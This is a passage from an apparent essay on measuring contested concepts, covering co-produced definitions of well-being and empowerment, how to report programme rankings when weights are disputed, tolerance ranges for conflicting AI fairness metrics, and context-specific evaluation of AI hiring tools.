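Manders's master's thesis, *Limits to co-production in philosophy of measurement* (2024), discusses a real case in which some health researchers want one definition of "empowerment" for all chronically ill patients, so that they can compare studies. But 22 of the 35 studies they reviewed concerned type 2 diabetes, and a definition that suits those patients may not suit people with other illnesses. Manders concludes that it can be acceptable to narrow a concept so that it fits the people it describes. Alexandrova and Fabian concede that their method may not be right for national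 statistics. In the care home, the wings could keep their own weights and also publish the changes in mood and autonomy separately, so that anyone could compare them.

Manders has a stronger objection about power. Patients depend on their doctors, and Manders doubts that a definition of empowerment based on equal power between them would be achievable or helpful. Co-production would also make patients partly responsible for a definition that could harm them in ways that are hard to foresee. Alexandrova and Fabian do write that people who have a say in a definition acquire some responsibility for its consequences.

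Manders is right that it would be unfair to blame patients for a definition that harmed them. But researchers could give patients a say, or even a veto, and remain responsible for the result. Definitions written without patients can also do harm. One that Manders cites equates empowerment in diabetes with understanding the disease and making the right choices about it, a standard that people with cognitive decline are likely to fail.

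Co-production may also make scales technically weaker. Patients sometimes consider an ability crucial to their quality of life, but the specialists who test the questionnaire remove the question about it because the answers have the wrong statistical properties. Alexandrova and Fabian accept that keeping such a question may involve a compromise, but they think this is sometimes worthwhile, because otherwise the specialists' judgement overrides that of the people whose lives the scale is about.

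### Three reports on the same care programmes

The town needs a report on its care programmes even if consultation ends without agreement. To show what the town can learn from different reports, suppose a third programme, R, joins P and Q.

| Programme | Change in mood | Change in autonomy | Score if mood weighs 0.5 | Score if mood weighs 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | +4 | −1 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Q | +1 | +3 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
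| R | +1 | +1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A conditional report names a standard and gives the result under it, such as "if mood has a weight of 0.8, P does the most for well-being". The town gets a complete ranking, which it can use if it accepts the weight. But a councillor or a journalist may repeat the ranking without the condition. The report is more useful if it also gives the weight at which the ranking changes. For P and Q, that weight is 4/7, so the town only has to agree on whether the weight on mood is above or below 4/7.

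Another kind of report gives only the comparisons that hold under every admissible standard, meaning every standard that the evaluator is prepared to take seriously. Economists use Lorenz dominance in a similar way to compare income distributions. Suppose the evaluator admits any weight on mood, w, from 0.5 to 0.8. The differences between the programmes' scores are

P − Q = 7w − 4

P − R = 5w − 2

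Q − R = 2 − 2w

Each difference changes in a straight line as w rises, so the evaluator only has to check the two ends of the range. P and Q both beat R at both ends, so they beat it everywhere in between. But P trails Q by 0.5 at one end and leads by 1.6 at the other, so the report leaves them unranked. The town can drop R without settling its argument about autonomy, but the report doesn't help it choose between P and Q.

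Averaging the scores over the whole range would not resolve the disagreement, because it gives the same scores as choosing the middle weight, 0.65. P would win by 2.25 to 1.7, but people who favour 0.5 have no reason to accept the middle weight.

The choice of admissible standards is itself a value judgement, and it can determine what the report contains.

| Admissible weights on mood | P or Q | P or R | Q or R |
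|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.8 | P | P | Q |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | Unranked | P | Q |
| 0.3 to 0.8 | Unranked | Unranked | Q |

An evaluator who excludes weights below 0.6 can report that P is best by every admissible standard. This sounds like agreement, but she has left out the people who disagree. If she admits the family that rejects any loss of autonomy, P no longer beats R either. Only the comparison between Q and R stays the same under most such choices, because Q is at least as good as R on both mood and autonomy. An evaluator can draw fewer conclusions as she admits more views, so she needs to publish her reasons for excluding any.

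The remaining option is to publish the changes in mood and autonomy as separate figures, side by side. This gives the town the most information about what each programme does and prevents a gain in mood from hiding a loss of autonomy. But the town must then weigh one against the other itself. That is manageable with two measures and three programmes, but with 20 measures, councillors might pick the figures that support the programme they already preferred.

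An evaluator could combine the three reports by publishing the separate changes, stating the range of weights over which R ranks below both P and Q, and giving 4/7 as the weight at which P overtakes Q. This takes a few lines and would be more useful to most readers than a single score.

### Tolerating conflict between metrics

Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, recommend keeping conflicting metrics side by side when evaluating AI systems. They argue that different definitions of fairness or neutrality represent different people's values, so dropping a definition leaves out the people whose values it represents. They also think that several metrics together preserve more of a concept's meaning than any one alone.

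The advice to include all possible metrics goes too far, because someone has to make a shortlist, as with definitions of well-being. Some metrics should also be dropped, such as statistical parity when used as a general requirement for predictions.

Dai and Xiao also claim that a model trained to satisfy several conflicting metrics is less likely to exploit the quirks of any one. They cite a medical imaging study in which a privacy requirement made a model perform slightly worse on data from its own hospital but better on data from others. This is a reason to train models on several objectives, but it doesn't show that people make better decisions when they see several metrics.

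One proposal is to set a tolerance range for each metric, so that a system passes if it comes close enough on all of them. This is meant to answer the expected objection that conflicting metrics will confuse regulators. It draws on work by Andrew Bell and colleagues, who studied 18 real datasets and found many models that were approximately fair by several definitions at once.

The two groups from the discussion of Chouldechova's equation show how this could work. Suppose a court uses a stricter cut-off for the first group, whose base rate is higher, with these results:

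| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| False-negative rate | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| False-positive rate | 15% | 7.5% | 7.5 points |

The tool passes if the court tolerates gaps of up to 10 points between the two groups' rates. But people in the first group who would never reoffend are twice as likely as those in the second to be labelled high risk, so a court that instead limited the ratio between the rates to 1.5 would reject the same tool. A tolerance range therefore needs the same kind of justification as a weight.

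Dai and Xiao acknowledge that acceptable ranges depend on the setting, including its risks, its laws and the priorities of the people involved. They propose a "Metric Provenance Sheet", which would record what each metric measures, its limitations, and whose values it reflects or omits. The sheet would help readers most if it also gave the reasons for those ranges.

### Starting from the place where an AI system will be used

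*Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* recommends that organizations decide what matters in their own setting before they choose AI metrics. An evaluation team interviews the people who will use the system, oversee it, or feel its effects, and studies the organization's documents. The team then groups and filters these people's concerns, defines each one, and lists what it could observe as evidence, producing a short document called a Context Brief.

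The running example is a publicly owned rail operator that wants an AI system to rank job applicants and answer recruiters' questions about them. A manager who asks whether the tool saves staff time or creates rework is concerned about productivity, while one who asks whether employees are losing critical skills is concerned about over-reliance.

The brief also describes how the system could cause such effects. Recruiters short of time might trust the applicants at the top of the list. A benchmark score for the model can't measure this, so the operator would have to watch recruiters at work and record how often they override the ranking. This is the proposal's main strength, because it can stop an organization from buying a system based on a test that has little to do with its problem.

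It is less clear whose concerns will end up in the brief. The rail example includes job applicants among the affected groups, but its sample brief lists only recruiters, a hiring manager and an operations representative as stakeholders. An applicant might care most about an explanation for a rejection, which none of the example's four main concerns covers. The proposal also allows a language model to stand in for stakeholders as a "lightweight elicitation tool" when direct contact is difficult, although it warns that informal knowledge usually has to come from people. Applicants would have no say in the definition if a model guessed what they want.

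Context specification also doesn't settle conflicts between the concerns it identifies. If the system saves recruiters a day a week but rejects more good applicants from one region, the operator still has to decide whether to use it.

### Evidence that these procedures help

There is little evidence that any of these procedures leads to better decisions. The Turn2us project had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the charity helped people more than it would have with a definition written by academics. Turn2us' *Lived experts lead on developing a new way of tackling poverty* says that involving people with lived experience makes the theory more legitimate. That is plausible, but legitimacy is a different benefit from better results for the charity's clients.

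The rail operator is hypothetical, and the proposal calls for trials in real organizations with ordinary limits on time, staff and money. It notes that many organizations lack the skills for this kind of consultation and that their internal documents are often incomplete or out of date.

Dai and Xiao cite a study in which child-welfare workers helped define fairness and held substantially different views of it. They also cite interactive tools that let people explore trade-offs between metrics. Such work shows that people can take part in choosing metrics. Dai and Xiao call for research on how people use conflicting metrics to make decisions.

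People who disagree about the standard will also disagree about which decisions are better, so researchers could test whether a report helps people act on their own values. They could ask councillors to write down the weights they give to mood and autonomy, then show half of them a single score for each care programme and the other half the separate changes with the 4/7 threshold. If the fuller report works, councillors who see it should be more likely to choose the programme that fits their weights than those who see the single score.
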